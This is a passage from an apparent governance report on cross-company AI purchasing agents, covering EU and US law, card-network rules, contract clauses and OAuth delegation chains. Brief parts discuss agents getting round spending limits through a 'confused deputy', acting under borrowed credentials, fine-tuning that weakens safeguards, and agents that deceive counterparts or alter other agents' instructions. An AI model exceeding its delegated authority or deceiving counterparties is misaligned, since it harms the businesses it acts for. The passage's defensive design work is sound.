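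Few vendors will come near the threshold. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens would have needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes the threshold 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of purchasing records would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. Writing a system prompt or connecting new tools involves no training.

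Computation is easy to measure but only a rough indicator of risk, because a little training can weaken a model's safeguards. The rules for AI systems also still apply below the computation threshold, so fine-tuning the model inside a high-risk agent could still be a substantial modification of the agent.

### Who answers for personal data

The GDPR assigns roles to companies independently of their roles under the AI Act. A controller decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. Joint controllers make the controller's decisions together, must agree on who does what, and must each respond to people who exercise their rights. Each party's role depends on what it actually does, whatever the contract calls it.

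In the hiring case, the manufacturer would be the controller and the vendor its processor. The cloud host would be a further processor, which the vendor may bring in only with the manufacturer's authorisation. If the vendor also used the CVs to improve its product for its own benefit, it would be a controller for that use.

This arrangement is harder to apply when an agent chooses its own tools. Suppose the agent finds a background-checking service on the web and sends it the applicants' names. Nobody at the manufacturer or the vendor chose that service. European data protection authorities accept that a processor can decide technical details, such as which software to use, but they reserve "essential" choices for the controller, including who may have access to the data. The agent made one of those choices while running, when it sent the names to the service.

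Reed and colleagues argue that the controller remains responsible, because choosing an agent that can make such decisions is a decision about why and how to process data. Regulators have rejected similar excuses. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority dismissed the argument. Italy's regulator also held OpenAI responsible in 2023, when it temporarily banned ChatGPT over personal data in its outputs.

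Each of those cases had one organisation clearly in charge. They show that a controller cannot blame its software, but not how to divide responsibility between a manufacturer that allowed an agent to search the web and a vendor that designed it to send data to any service it found. The vendor might be a joint controller if it helped decide which outside services could receive applicants' data, and for what purpose. The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting the agent to services the manufacturer has approved.

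### When the reporting clocks start

Data breaches and serious AI incidents have separate reporting rules. A data breach includes the loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A serious AI incident involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Ranking applicants in a way that unlawfully discriminates could fall into that last group.

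| Event | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach | Processor to controller | Without undue delay after the processor becomes aware |
| Personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | Controller to the data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of the controller becoming aware |
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Provider to the market surveillance authority | As soon as the provider establishes a causal link or its reasonable likelihood, and within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware |
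| Serious incident involving a death | Provider to the market surveillance authority | As soon as the provider establishes or suspects a causal link, and within 10 days of awareness |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider to the market surveillance authority | Immediately, and within 2 days of awareness |

In a long supply chain, the authority can learn of a breach late even if the manufacturer meets the 72-hour deadline. If the host discovers a breach on Monday and tells the vendor on Wednesday, and the vendor tells the manufacturer on Friday, the manufacturer's 72 hours will normally start on Friday. The host and vendor might have broken their own obligations by waiting. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which rule is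 in force.

The provider's deadline for reporting a serious AI incident can start when the deployer becomes aware of it. The deployer must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duty. Freshfields notes that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. The manufacturer would be both provider and deployer of its hiring tool, so it could not pass on responsibility for it.

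Sources disagree on when the duty to report incidents starts. *Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act's incident rule, gives 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for the rest. The amending regulation delayed the rules that define high-risk systems but did not expressly delay Article 73. The most likely explanation is that the reporting rule is technically in force but covers no systems until the high-risk definition takes effect.

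Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report under a separate scheme. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes a two-day limit for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers may send an incomplete first report if they record what is missing.

### Supervising shared suppliers directly

Financial regulators face a version of this problem when many firms depend on one supplier. Suppose the manufacturer's bank uses an agent to check payments, and that agent runs on the same cloud host as the purchasing agent. A regulator could require the bank to negotiate better terms with the host, but hundreds of banks may have to do the same, and none can inspect the host's whole business. Reed and colleagues describe the few cloud and model providers behind these services as a possible single point of failure, which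 traditional outsourcing rules do not handle well.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets European supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical to finance and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can demand information, inspect suppliers and make recommendations, and a supplier that obstructs them can face daily penalties. The recommendations are not binding, but national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend their use of a supplier.

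The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", in which the Treasury chooses the suppliers and the financial regulators supervise them. Reed and colleagues expect major AI providers to come under it by the end of 2026, with governance duties like those of regulated financial firms. Both regimes cover services to the financial sector, so neither would directly help the manufacturer with a faulty purchase, although the manufacturer might benefit if the host became more reliable for everyone. Reed and colleagues add that data protection law can do much less to manage dependence on a few suppliers.

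### How US law differs

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so a company's duties depend on the state and the activity. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell people when they use it. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. California requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

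Colorado's legislature came closer to the EU approach in 2024 by passing separate duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems, but it postponed them before they took effect. A company hiring there needs to check the version now in force.

If the manufacturer used the agent to rank job applicants in Illinois, it would have duties as an employer, regardless of whose brand was on the agent or whether the vendor had sold it for purchasing or hiring. The Illinois hiring rule is simpler than Article 25, but it does not give the employer a right to the vendor's test results.

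### One answerable company or several

There is a practical case for making one regulated user answer for the whole system. A rejected job applicant can identify the employer but not the companies behind its software. The employer also chose to use the agent, benefits from it and can stop using it. Reed and colleagues show that the GDPR and UK financial regulation already tend towards this approach, because both require firms to achieve certain outcomes and, at least in theory, both disregard why a firm failed. A company that has to answer for its suppliers' mistakes has good reason to choose them carefully.

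That argument is weaker for a mid-sized manufacturer, which has little power to make a large developer disclose a model's weaknesses, however heavily the manufacturer could be fined for failing to manage them. The rule is also less strict in practice. Reed and colleagues explain that regulators often go easier on firms that follow official guidance, and that governance systems can only reduce risk, so a duty to achieve an outcome becomes something like a duty of due diligence. If so, an employer might follow every recommended step and face little penalty, while the developer whose model caused the problem faced none.

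Dividing duties by contribution and control, as Reed and colleagues prefer, would put some of the pressure on the companies that can fix the fault. It would also slow enforcement, because a regulator would have to establish what each company knew and could have done. Companies would still have an incentive not to look for problems, since what they found could count against them.

The better arrangement keeps one company answerable to the public and gives its suppliers specific duties that a regulator can enforce. A job applicant could then complain to the employer without investigating the supply chain, and the employer could get the records it needed to respond. The amended Article 25 moves in this direction by exposing suppliers to fines, but its exception for vendors that rule out high-risk use could leave the employer responsible for a system it cannot examine. DORA does not let suppliers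 opt out in that way, though direct supervision is practical only for a few large companies. Until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, there will be little evidence on whether the threat of fines gets buyers more information than they could get by asking.

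## Choosing a shared arrangement and writing the agreement

The AI Act does not specify how much warning the manufacturer gets before its agent's model changes, or how long it has to cancel a mistaken order. The companies have to agree on these terms themselves. They can sign a contract with each partner, join a platform whose operator sets the rules for everyone, form a consortium that decides jointly, or follow voluntary standards that no central authority enforces. Contracts, platforms and consortia can all produce what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, but agents that share only voluntary standards are still in an open environment.

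| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Who can suspend an agent | What it costs to join | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract between two organisations | The two companies, though the stronger one often supplies the draft | Each company can stop its own agent and refuse to deal with the other's | Legal and technical work for every new partner | The partners are too numerous, or the fault starts with a company outside the contract |
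| Platform | The operator | The operator, across the whole platform | Registration, technical integration, any fees, and acceptance of terms that the operator can change | The operator's interests conflict with a participant's, or the deal takes place elsewhere |
| Consortium | The members, by vote or consensus | Whoever the members authorise | Any membership fees, staff time and slower decisions | Members disagree, or use the rules against competitors |
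| Voluntary standards | The standard's authors, though each company chooses whether to adopt it | Each company, for its own agent only | Mostly software work | A company ignores the standard or falsely claims to follow it |

A contract suits a few valuable relationships. The manufacturer and its main valve supplier can write terms that fit how they trade, and each knows whom to call when something goes wrong. But if ten manufacturers each buy from the same 40 suppliers, they need 400 contracts, while a platform needs only 50 membership agreements. A platform operator can also exclude a misbehaving agent from dealing with anyone on the platform, which no pair of companies can do. In return, participants accept terms they did not write.

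The members of a consortium share the power to suspend an agent, so their voting rule matters. If every member has to agree, the company whose agent is misbehaving can veto the suspension. If a majority is enough, large members could shut out a small competitor. The members could instead let a duty officer suspend any agent for 72 hours, and require a vote of the uninvolved members to extend the suspension.

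Industry bodies working on purchases by AI agents have so far mostly written specifications. EMVCo, which the major card networks own jointly, published a draft framework for agent payments in September 2026. Google, Shopify and other companies developed the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft joined its technical council in April. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which helps merchants contest card disputes, describes both examples. Neither example shows how a consortium would handle a complaint about one member's agent.

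Voluntary standards are the easiest arrangements to join. For example, any company may use the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe and OpenAI maintain, under an open-source licence. A standard can give two companies' agents a common format for an order, but it cannot make either company pay for a mistake. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) notes that a protocol specifies how software describes and calls a tool, but usually not which tool an agent selects or how it ranks the alternatives. The valve supplier could follow the standard and still receive no orders because the company running the buyer's agent favours another seller.

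### How card networks govern agents' purchases

Card networks are the most developed example of a platform that sets terms for agents. They connect the buyer's bank, which issues the card, with the seller's acquirer, the bank or payment company that processes its card sales. The valve supplier accepts terms from its acquirer rather than negotiating with the network, and Visa refers merchants to their acquirer agreements for requirements beyond its own rules. When a buyer disputes a payment, the issuer may be able to reverse it through a chargeback. The network's rules determine which grounds count and what evidence each side can submit.

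Agents fit badly into these rules. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that the networks recognise two types of payment. In a cardholder-initiated payment, the buyer takes part at the time of purchase. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a subscription renewal, the seller charges a stored card and links the charge to an earlier payment that the buyer authenticated.

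An agent that buys from a new seller next week meets neither definition, because the buyer is absent and the purchase has no earlier payment to link to. The bank's security check may ask for a text-message code or a fingerprint, which the agent cannot supply. An exemption for secure corporate payments is currently the closest fit, so a manufacturer may solve this more easily than a household.

Visa responded with express rules for agents, dated to 18 April 2026 in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow describes the 24 October edition. A provider of purchasing agents must obtain the cardholder's consent and verify their identity before it stores a card or acts on instructions. The instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria the cardholder has defined. The provider must keep order confirmations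 available for at least 120 days. Visa may disqualify a provider.

Visa's October rules make the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes and create no separate dispute procedure. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, an unsigned newsletter article, quotes the clause as treating the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Both accounts are secondary. Visa has renumbered the section since earlier editions, so a contract that relies on it should cite the edition as well as the section number.

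Suppose the purchasing agent pays by Visa card for 400 brass valves when the engineers needed steel ones. The order is within budget, and the supplier delivers what the agent requested. The manufacturer would probably have to absorb the cost or persuade the supplier to take the valves back. If the valves never arrived, the manufacturer could use the ordinary dispute process, because the existing rules still apply.

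A dispute over what the manufacturer had asked for would be harder to settle. TinyFish notes that the records Visa requires preserve the order but not the agent's reasons for choosing it. Visa's and Mastercard's public guides include no dispute code specific to agents. An instruction to buy "valves suitable for hot water" could lead to months of argument over whether brass was a reasonable choice.

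Mastercard has taken a different approach. FBT Gibbons found in April 2026 that its public transaction rules did not cover agents, although Mastercard runs programmes for registering them. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* presents certification as a way for merchants to work with agents from any AI platform. Chargeflow reports that Mastercard's expansion of these programmes in September added ways to verify agents and record buyers' intentions, but no dispute rules. Anyone contesting an agent's purchase therefore has to rely on rules that Mastercard wrote for purchases by people.

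In April 2026, American Express announced that it would itself cover some losses on purchases by registered agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits the cover to certain US credit cards and to agents that use the company's developer kit and have sent it the purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated. The cover applies when the purchase deviates from that intent, but the cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. The brass valves might qualify if the recorded intent specified steel, but probably not if it specified only "valves".

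These procedures don't apply to payments made outside the card networks. FBT Gibbons cites x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Payments settle at once, and neither side has a right to a chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but they usually do so at the request of a court or government. The manufacturer should therefore specify which payment methods its agent may use, since an agent that switches methods to save a fee could give up the right to reverse a bad payment.

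Consumer law may help households, but lawyers disagree about how much. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, considers it largely settled that, between user and bank, a user who gives credentials to a person or an AI system is responsible for what follows, unless the bank had notice that the user had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. Chargeflow considers it an open question whether an AI agent counts as a person to whom the consumer has given access, and found no guidance from the federal consumer finance regulator. Goodwin sees more uncertainty about responsibility between the user and the company running the agent. A manufacturer does not have a consumer account, so its contract with the vendor is even more important.

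Card networks show that a platform can impose common rules on companies that have never dealt with each other, but they are a weaker model for correcting mistakes. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that chargeback periods and evidence rules were developed for commerce at human speed, and that there is no settled way to reverse payments made through a chain of agents. Visa's clause gives merchants some assurance that an agent's order is good, but it does so by leaving the risk with the cardholder, who had no part in writing the clause.

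### Work that may have to stay in one organisation

Under Visa's clause, an outside provider can carry out a purchase while the cardholder remains responsible for it. Hydari and Muzaffar have developed a theory about separating these two roles, which usually go together. It predicts that some work will stay inside one organisation even when the software would allow several companies to share it.

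The theory concerns "accountability assets", which include evidence trails, review procedures, approval rights and records of who signed what. They are valuable because they make an AI system's outputs "legitimate, auditable, reviewable, and assignable to a responsible party". A company can buy a cheap and accurate analysis from an outside service and still be unable to use it, because nobody can show how the service reached its conclusion or will sign for it.

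Hydari and Muzaffar observe that agents make it cheaper to find and combine outside services, which should encourage companies to split up their work. How far they split it depends on the cost of verifying that an output is correct and defensible, and on whether responsibility for the output can move to another organisation, for example through a warranty or insurance. If checking is cheap and responsibility can move, a company can safely buy the work as a component. Otherwise, the company that has to defend the result will keep control of the evidence, review and sign-off, although it may still pay others for computation.

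Purchasing involves both kinds of work. An outside service can score a supplier's risk from sanctions lists, accounts and delivery records. The manufacturer can check the score against its inputs, and the service can guarantee the score's accuracy. Approving the supplier is different, because named people at the manufacturer have to justify the decision under company policy. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore predict a "dual-track" arrangement, in which the manufacturer buys the score but approves suppliers itself.

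They also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when business rules move out of managed systems into informal instructions to agents. An employee might tell the purchasing agent to prefer sellers that deliver within two weeks. That instruction then becomes purchasing policy, but it has no owner, version history or test record. After a year of such instructions, somebody has to find them all and reconcile them with the official rules.

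Little evidence supports the theory. Hydari and Muzaffar have not tested any of their seven propositions. Their six examples, which range from document extraction to clinical decisions, are illustrations chosen for contrast. The closest match to purchasing is a 2022 account of Walmart's automated negotiations, in which Walmart kept control of the negotiating limits and the approvals. That is consistent with the theory, but the account is too old to reveal much about current agents, and a cautious company might have done the same for other reasons.

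The theory is also partly circular, because an organisation that cannot transfer responsibility to another would naturally keep control of the sign-off. A better test would examine what happens when responsibility becomes easier to transfer. American Express's cover might make this possible. If the theory is right, cardholders with the cover should delegate more purchases to outside agents than similar cardholders without it. Hydari and Muzaffar themselves suggest studying the effects of new regulations, certification schemes and liability rulings.

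Even without such tests, it is useful to check the two conditions before anyone drafts a contract. If the manufacturer cannot verify a decision or transfer responsibility for it, the manufacturer should keep making that decision itself, even if the vendor's product makes it easy to hand over.

### Agreeing what the words mean

Two companies can exchange a correctly formatted message and still interpret it differently, as with the coffee order that meant bags to one side and crates to the other. A disagreement about what counts as an order can cost more. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent writes, "We can take 400 at $48." The supplier's agent might record a sale while the manufacturer's system records a price enquiry. A $20,000 spending limit would not catch the mistake because the total is $19,200.

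The agreement could provide that an order exists only after the two agents exchange two specific messages, and that any other message is negotiation. First, the buyer's agent sends an order marked as binding, with the item code, unit, quantity, currency, total price and delivery date in fixed formats. The supplier's agent then confirms the order by returning the same values.

"Authorised" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the agent signed in with valid credentials, that the purchase was within its limits, or that a person approved this particular order. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for a group that develops digital identity standards, Bucci and Lu warn that organisations may interpret and enforce the same grant of authority differently. A digital credential may also omit conditions that the person granting the authority assumed. If freight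 on the valves costs $1,100, bringing the total to $20,300, whether the agent exceeded its authority depends on whether the limit includes freight.

No list of definitions will cover every case, so the agreement also needs a default. Bucci and Lu recommend refusing an action whenever a system cannot confirm authorisation, including during a network failure. For the two companies, no order would exist until a person had resolved any missing or conflicting details. The delays would lose them some sales, but this usually costs less than a dispute over goods already in transit.

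### The clauses

The manufacturer needs at least two agreements, one with the vendor that provides its agent and one with each supplier whose agent it deals with. The terms below are examples that a lawyer would have to adapt to the trade and the governing law.

| Clause | Agreement with | Example term | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Supplier | Neither agent may invent rival bids, misstate stock or try to alter the other agent's instructions | Telling deception from an honest error |
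| Model changes | Vendor | 30 days' notice and access for testing; urgent security fixes can go live at once, with notice the same day | The vendor may get less notice from the developer |
| Audit | Both | Access to records of the manufacturer's own transactions, and an independent auditor's report on shared systems | Trade secrets and other customers' data |
| Suspension | Both | Either side may suspend dealings for 24 hours on reasonable suspicion of a fault | A party might use the clause to escape a bad price |
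| Incident notice | Both | Whoever finds a fault tells every affected party directly within 48 hours | The parties may not know one another |
| Cancellation | Supplier | Either side may cancel a mistaken order within four working hours, or until dispatch if that is sooner | Buyers might cancel because they found a lower price |
| Liability cap | Both | A stated maximum, with a list of losses it does not cover | The stronger party usually sets the figure |
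| Exit | Vendor | Return of order records and agent instructions in a usable format, and a plan for open orders | Instructions may work only in the vendor's product |

Some of these promises depend on contracts that the manufacturer will never see. If the developer gives the vendor 14 days' warning of a new model, the vendor cannot safely promise the manufacturer 30 days unless the developer still offers the old model and the vendor can keep it running. The manufacturer should ask how much notice the vendor receives, and whether the vendor can stay on an earlier version while customers test the new one.

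A suspension clause has to deal with orders already under way. Bucci and Lu note that an agent may be completing a purchase at the moment its principal tries to stop it, and that this race between using authority and withdrawing it is unavoidable. The agreement could allow confirmed orders to proceed and cancel all others. It should also specify who can restart trading. If only the party that suspended trading can restart it, the other party needs a time limit or a quick route to an independent decision.

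Cancellation periods also have a drawback. A buyer that can cancel for any reason can reserve valves from one seller for free while its agent keeps looking for a better offer. Allowing cancellation only for mistakes makes this less tempting, but the parties may disagree about what counts as a mistake. A small cancellation fee may work better for routine goods, while custom parts might need a person's approval before production starts, with no right to cancel afterwards.

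FBT Gibbons gives banks similar advice on contracts for agent payments. It recommends settling who bears the loss from a disputed purchase, how the parties divide liability, and what records they must preserve. It also recommends audit rights, information about the models, and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses), because AI companies outside banking generally do not have to validate their models to the standard that banks do. The manufacturer is in a similar position when its vendor faces lighter rules than it does.

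The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI provide a partial template. A network of public buyers updated them in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. One version covers high-risk systems, and a lighter one covers others, including an agent that buys valves. The high-risk version is strong on the subjects the AI Act regulates, such as risk management, data quality, documentation, logging and human oversight. It also gives the buyer audit rights and requires the supplier to correct a system that does not comply.

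Both versions are meant to be attached to a larger contract, which still has to cover payment, acceptance, intellectual property and liability. They also assume one public buyer and one supplier. The manufacturer could attach the lighter version to its agreement with the vendor and save a lot of drafting, but it would have to write its own definition of an order and its own rules for suspending or cancelling a deal with another company's agent.

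### How 48 hours becomes six days

Short notice periods can add up to a long delay when several contracts form a chain. Suppose the developer discovers that its new model misreads quantities. Its contract allows 48 hours to tell the cloud host, the host then has 48 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor has another 48 hours to tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer might not find out for six days.

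| Party | Latest notice if each company tells the next | Latest notice if the developer tells everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Wednesday, 9 a.m. (48 hours) | Wednesday, 9 a.m. (48 hours) |
| Software vendor | Friday, 9 a.m. (96 hours) | Wednesday, 9 a.m. (48 hours) |
| Manufacturer | Sunday, 9 a.m. (144 hours) | Wednesday, 9 a.m. (48 hours) |

Even if all three suppliers met their deadlines, the manufacturer would not learn of the fault for 144 hours. If its agent places five orders a day, it could make 30 purchases in that time, compared with ten under direct notice. Adding companies to the chain increases the first number but not the second.

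The companies could instead shorten each period to 16 hours, which would also bring the total down to 48. But that requires changing three contracts, and the warning would still not get through if one company forgot to pass it on. If each company has a 90% chance of passing it on in time, independently of the others, the warning arrives on time only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Direct notice doesn't depend on intermediaries, and keeping the old duty to pass messages on provides a backup.

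The developer may not know that the manufacturer exists, and the vendor may not want to disclose its customer list. A shared notification service would solve both problems. Each company would register an address for urgent notices, and the service would forward the developer's warning to everyone using the affected model without revealing their names. The cloud host could run it, or the parties could appoint someone independent.

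The manufacturer also has no contract with the developer, so it may have no right to enforce the developer's promise. Its agreement with the vendor should require the vendor to obtain direct notice from the companies above it, and to take responsibility if it fails to do so. Where the law allows, the developer's contract could also let downstream users enforce the notice clause themselves.

If the 48 hours start only when the developer has confirmed the cause, an investigation could delay the warning by weeks. It is better to start them at reasonable suspicion and accept a short first message that lists the affected versions and suggests precautions. Some warnings will be false alarms, but the manufacturer can respond to an uncertain one by requiring human approval for a few days, without shutting the agent down. None of these contractual periods extends a statutory reporting deadline.

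### When one side cannot negotiate

A mid-sized manufacturer usually can't obtain such terms from model developers or cloud hosts, which sell to many customers on standard terms. Nor can it renegotiate the rules of a card network such as Visa for its own purchases. The vendor and the supplier may want its business enough to make concessions, so the manufacturer should focus on negotiating with them. It should also ask the vendor, which has a larger account with the developer, to seek better terms there.

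Standard clauses make negotiation easier by giving both sides a draft that neither wrote to its own advantage, but a powerful seller can still refuse them. A city government can put the EU model clauses into its tender documents and reject bidders that don't accept them. A private company buying a few licences doesn't have that leverage.

Organisations can gain some bargaining power by negotiating together. A trade association with 200 members could negotiate one agreement with a software vendor, which would spare the vendor 200 separate negotiations and give it a reason to cooperate. The members would need legal advice, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree, and they should keep prices and purchasing plans out of the discussion. Even a large association may have little influence over a developer with millions of customers.

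Mandatory rules apply even to companies that have no reason to bargain. The AI Act's requirement for written agreements with component suppliers applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not help with valves. The EU's Data Act goes further by making certain unfair terms about data unenforceable when one business imposes them on another. For consumers, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Chargeflow says that it would require companies offering shopping agents to let each customer choose whether to confirm every purchase, some or none, and that customers would keep their consumer rights whichever they chose. The Act is still a proposal, and it would not protect a manufacturer.

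Legislators revise mandatory terms slowly, and a rule that suits office supplies may be wrong for custom machinery. The best candidates for mandatory terms are duties that a supplier can perform for all its customers at once, such as warning them of faults, announcing model changes and returning their records when they leave. Cancellation periods and liability caps vary more between trades, so the case for leaving them to negotiation is stronger, with some protection against grossly unfair terms.

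A company that cannot get the terms it wants can still decide how much to entrust to the agent. If the vendor refuses to give notice of model changes, the manufacturer might cut the agent's limit from $20,000 to $2,000 and have a buyer confirm anything larger. Those checks take staff time, and the manufacturer should add the cost of that time to the product's price when it compares vendors.

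## Giving an agent authority that another organisation can check

A contract can limit the purchasing agent to orders of up to $20,000, but the supplier's software may have only seconds to decide whether to accept an order. In that time, the software has to establish which company the agent belongs to, who authorised it, what it may do, and whether that authority is still in force. The agent therefore needs to carry evidence of this that the supplier's software can check.

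Most of this evidence relies on digital signatures. A company keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced a signature, and that nobody has altered the signed statement since.

### What a shared login hides

The quickest way to connect an agent to a supplier's ordering system is to give it an existing login. If the purchasing manager lends the agent their login and it orders 400 valves at 3 a.m., the supplier's records will show that the manager placed the order. The supplier cannot tell from those records that it was the agent. This is impersonation, in which an agent acts with its principal's credentials and the records show only the principal.

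Shared accounts cause a similar problem. If the purchasing agent, a stock-control program and two contractors all use one account, nobody can tell from the account name which of them placed an order. Reid and colleagues also describe an agent that serves several people without recording who requested each task. They recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, linking that identifier to a named owner, and treating the agent as a separate user in the company's identity system. They write that mature standards already make this possible inside one company, and cite *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), which South and colleagues wrote for the OpenID Foundation, a body that maintains sign-in standards.

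A borrowed login also tends to give the agent too much power, since the manager may be able to approve invoices as well as place orders. If the agent misbehaves, changing the password locks out the manager too. Human approval loses much of its value as evidence. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, points out that when an agent runs with a person's credentials, no record can prove that the approver was someone other than the agent. Reece submitted this draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

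### How token exchange records a delegation

Delegation keeps both the manager and the agent identifiable. The main published method builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets software use an account without knowing its password. The software receives a token, a piece of data that represents permission to do certain things, from an authorization server. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard also known as RFC 8693, describe how software can trade one token for another. The manufacturer could use it as follows:

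1. The purchasing manager signs in to the manufacturer's authorization server and receives a token that identifies them. An optional field, "may_act", names the purchasing agent as a party that may act for the manager.
2. The agent obtains a second token, which identifies the agent itself.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the server and requests a new one for the supplier's ordering service.
4. The server checks both tokens against its own policy and issues a new token that identifies the manager and the agent.
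5. The agent presents the new token to the supplier, whose software checks it before accepting an order.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "iss" | The server that issued the token | The manufacturer's authorization server |
| "sub" | The party on whose behalf the agent acts | The purchasing manager |
| "act" | The party that is acting | The purchasing agent |
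| "aud" | The intended recipient | The supplier's ordering service |
| "scope" | Permissions | Request quotes, place orders |
| "exp" | Expiry time | 11:15 a.m. on Thursday |

The "act" field distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If the agent sends only the manager's token in step 3, the new token can identify only the manager. Jones and colleagues allow both methods and leave the choice to whoever runs the server, so a supplier that wants to know whether it is dealing with an agent must require tokens with an "act" field.

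A token's "scope" lists its permissions as short labels that each service defines for itself, so the two companies would have to agree separately on how to express a $20,000 limit. A token for several recipients grants every listed permission at each of them. If the agent requests a single token to get quotes from a freight company and place orders with the valve supplier, that token also lets it place orders with the freight company. Requesting a separate token for each company avoids this.

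Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can use it. To make a stolen token less useful, the server can tie it to a private key that the agent must use whenever it presents the token. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), an IETF draft on identifying software that runs across several systems, requires software to prove that it holds the matching key.

### When one agent passes work to another

The purchasing agent might ask a freight agent to book a delivery. The freight agent's token still has the manager in the "sub" field, but "act" now identifies the freight agent. A second "act" field, nested inside the first, identifies the purchasing agent. Each further delegation adds a layer, with the current actor outermost and the earliest innermost.

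Jones and colleagues require a recipient to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are listed only for information. If the freight company trusts the freight agent but distrusts the purchasing agent, it cannot refuse the booking merely because the purchasing agent appears earlier in the chain.

The rule keeps access decisions simple and makes sense when the recipient trusts the issuing server to have checked each step. But the nested fields identify the earlier actors without recording what each was allowed to do, so the freight company cannot tell from them whether the freight agent received more authority than the purchasing agent was allowed to give. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for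 preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a chain across successive exchanges.

### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. If Gᵢ is the set of actions that the i-th grant permits, Lᵢ its spending limit and Tᵢ its expiry time, then after n steps:

Permitted actions = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

Spending limit = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

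Expiry = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in every grant. The last agent in the chain therefore gets only those shared actions, with the lowest spending limit and the earliest expiry in any grant.

| Grant | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to purchasing agent | Request quotes, order valves, order pumps | $20,000 | Friday, 5 p.m. |
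| Purchasing agent to negotiating agent | Request quotes, order valves | $12,000 | Thursday, noon |
| Negotiating agent to ordering agent | Order valves, cancel orders | $15,000 | Friday, noon |
| **What the ordering agent may do** | Order valves | $12,000 | Thursday, noon |

The negotiating agent tried to add the power to cancel orders, raise the limit to $15,000 and extend the deadline. None of these changes had any effect, because the negotiating agent did not have that authority itself.

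The formula limits each chain separately, not total spending. If the purchasing agent gives two negotiating agents $12,000 each, they can spend $24,000 together without either exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to track the remaining budget and reserve money from it before an agent commits to an order.

When an agent delegates part of its authority, it should pass on every existing condition and may add more. If the manufacturer requires a person to approve orders above $5,000, Reece would attach that requirement to the delegated authority, so that later agents could make it stricter but not remove it.

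An agent might also get round its limits by asking a more powerful agent for help. Security engineers call the powerful agent a "confused deputy" if it wrongly treats the request as authorised. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to this mistake, because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend checking authorisation again before every privileged action. Reece would also check whether the principal is entitled to the specific item requested. Otherwise, a vendor's agent that serves several manufacturers and is allowed to open price agreements could use that permission for one manufacturer to open a competitor's agreement.

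The supplier may be unable to confirm that any of this happened. According to Reece, often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later grant from exceeding an earlier one. Each delegator could instead sign its grant and attach the previous one, which would let the supplier apply the formula itself.

### When the supplier does not recognise the issuer

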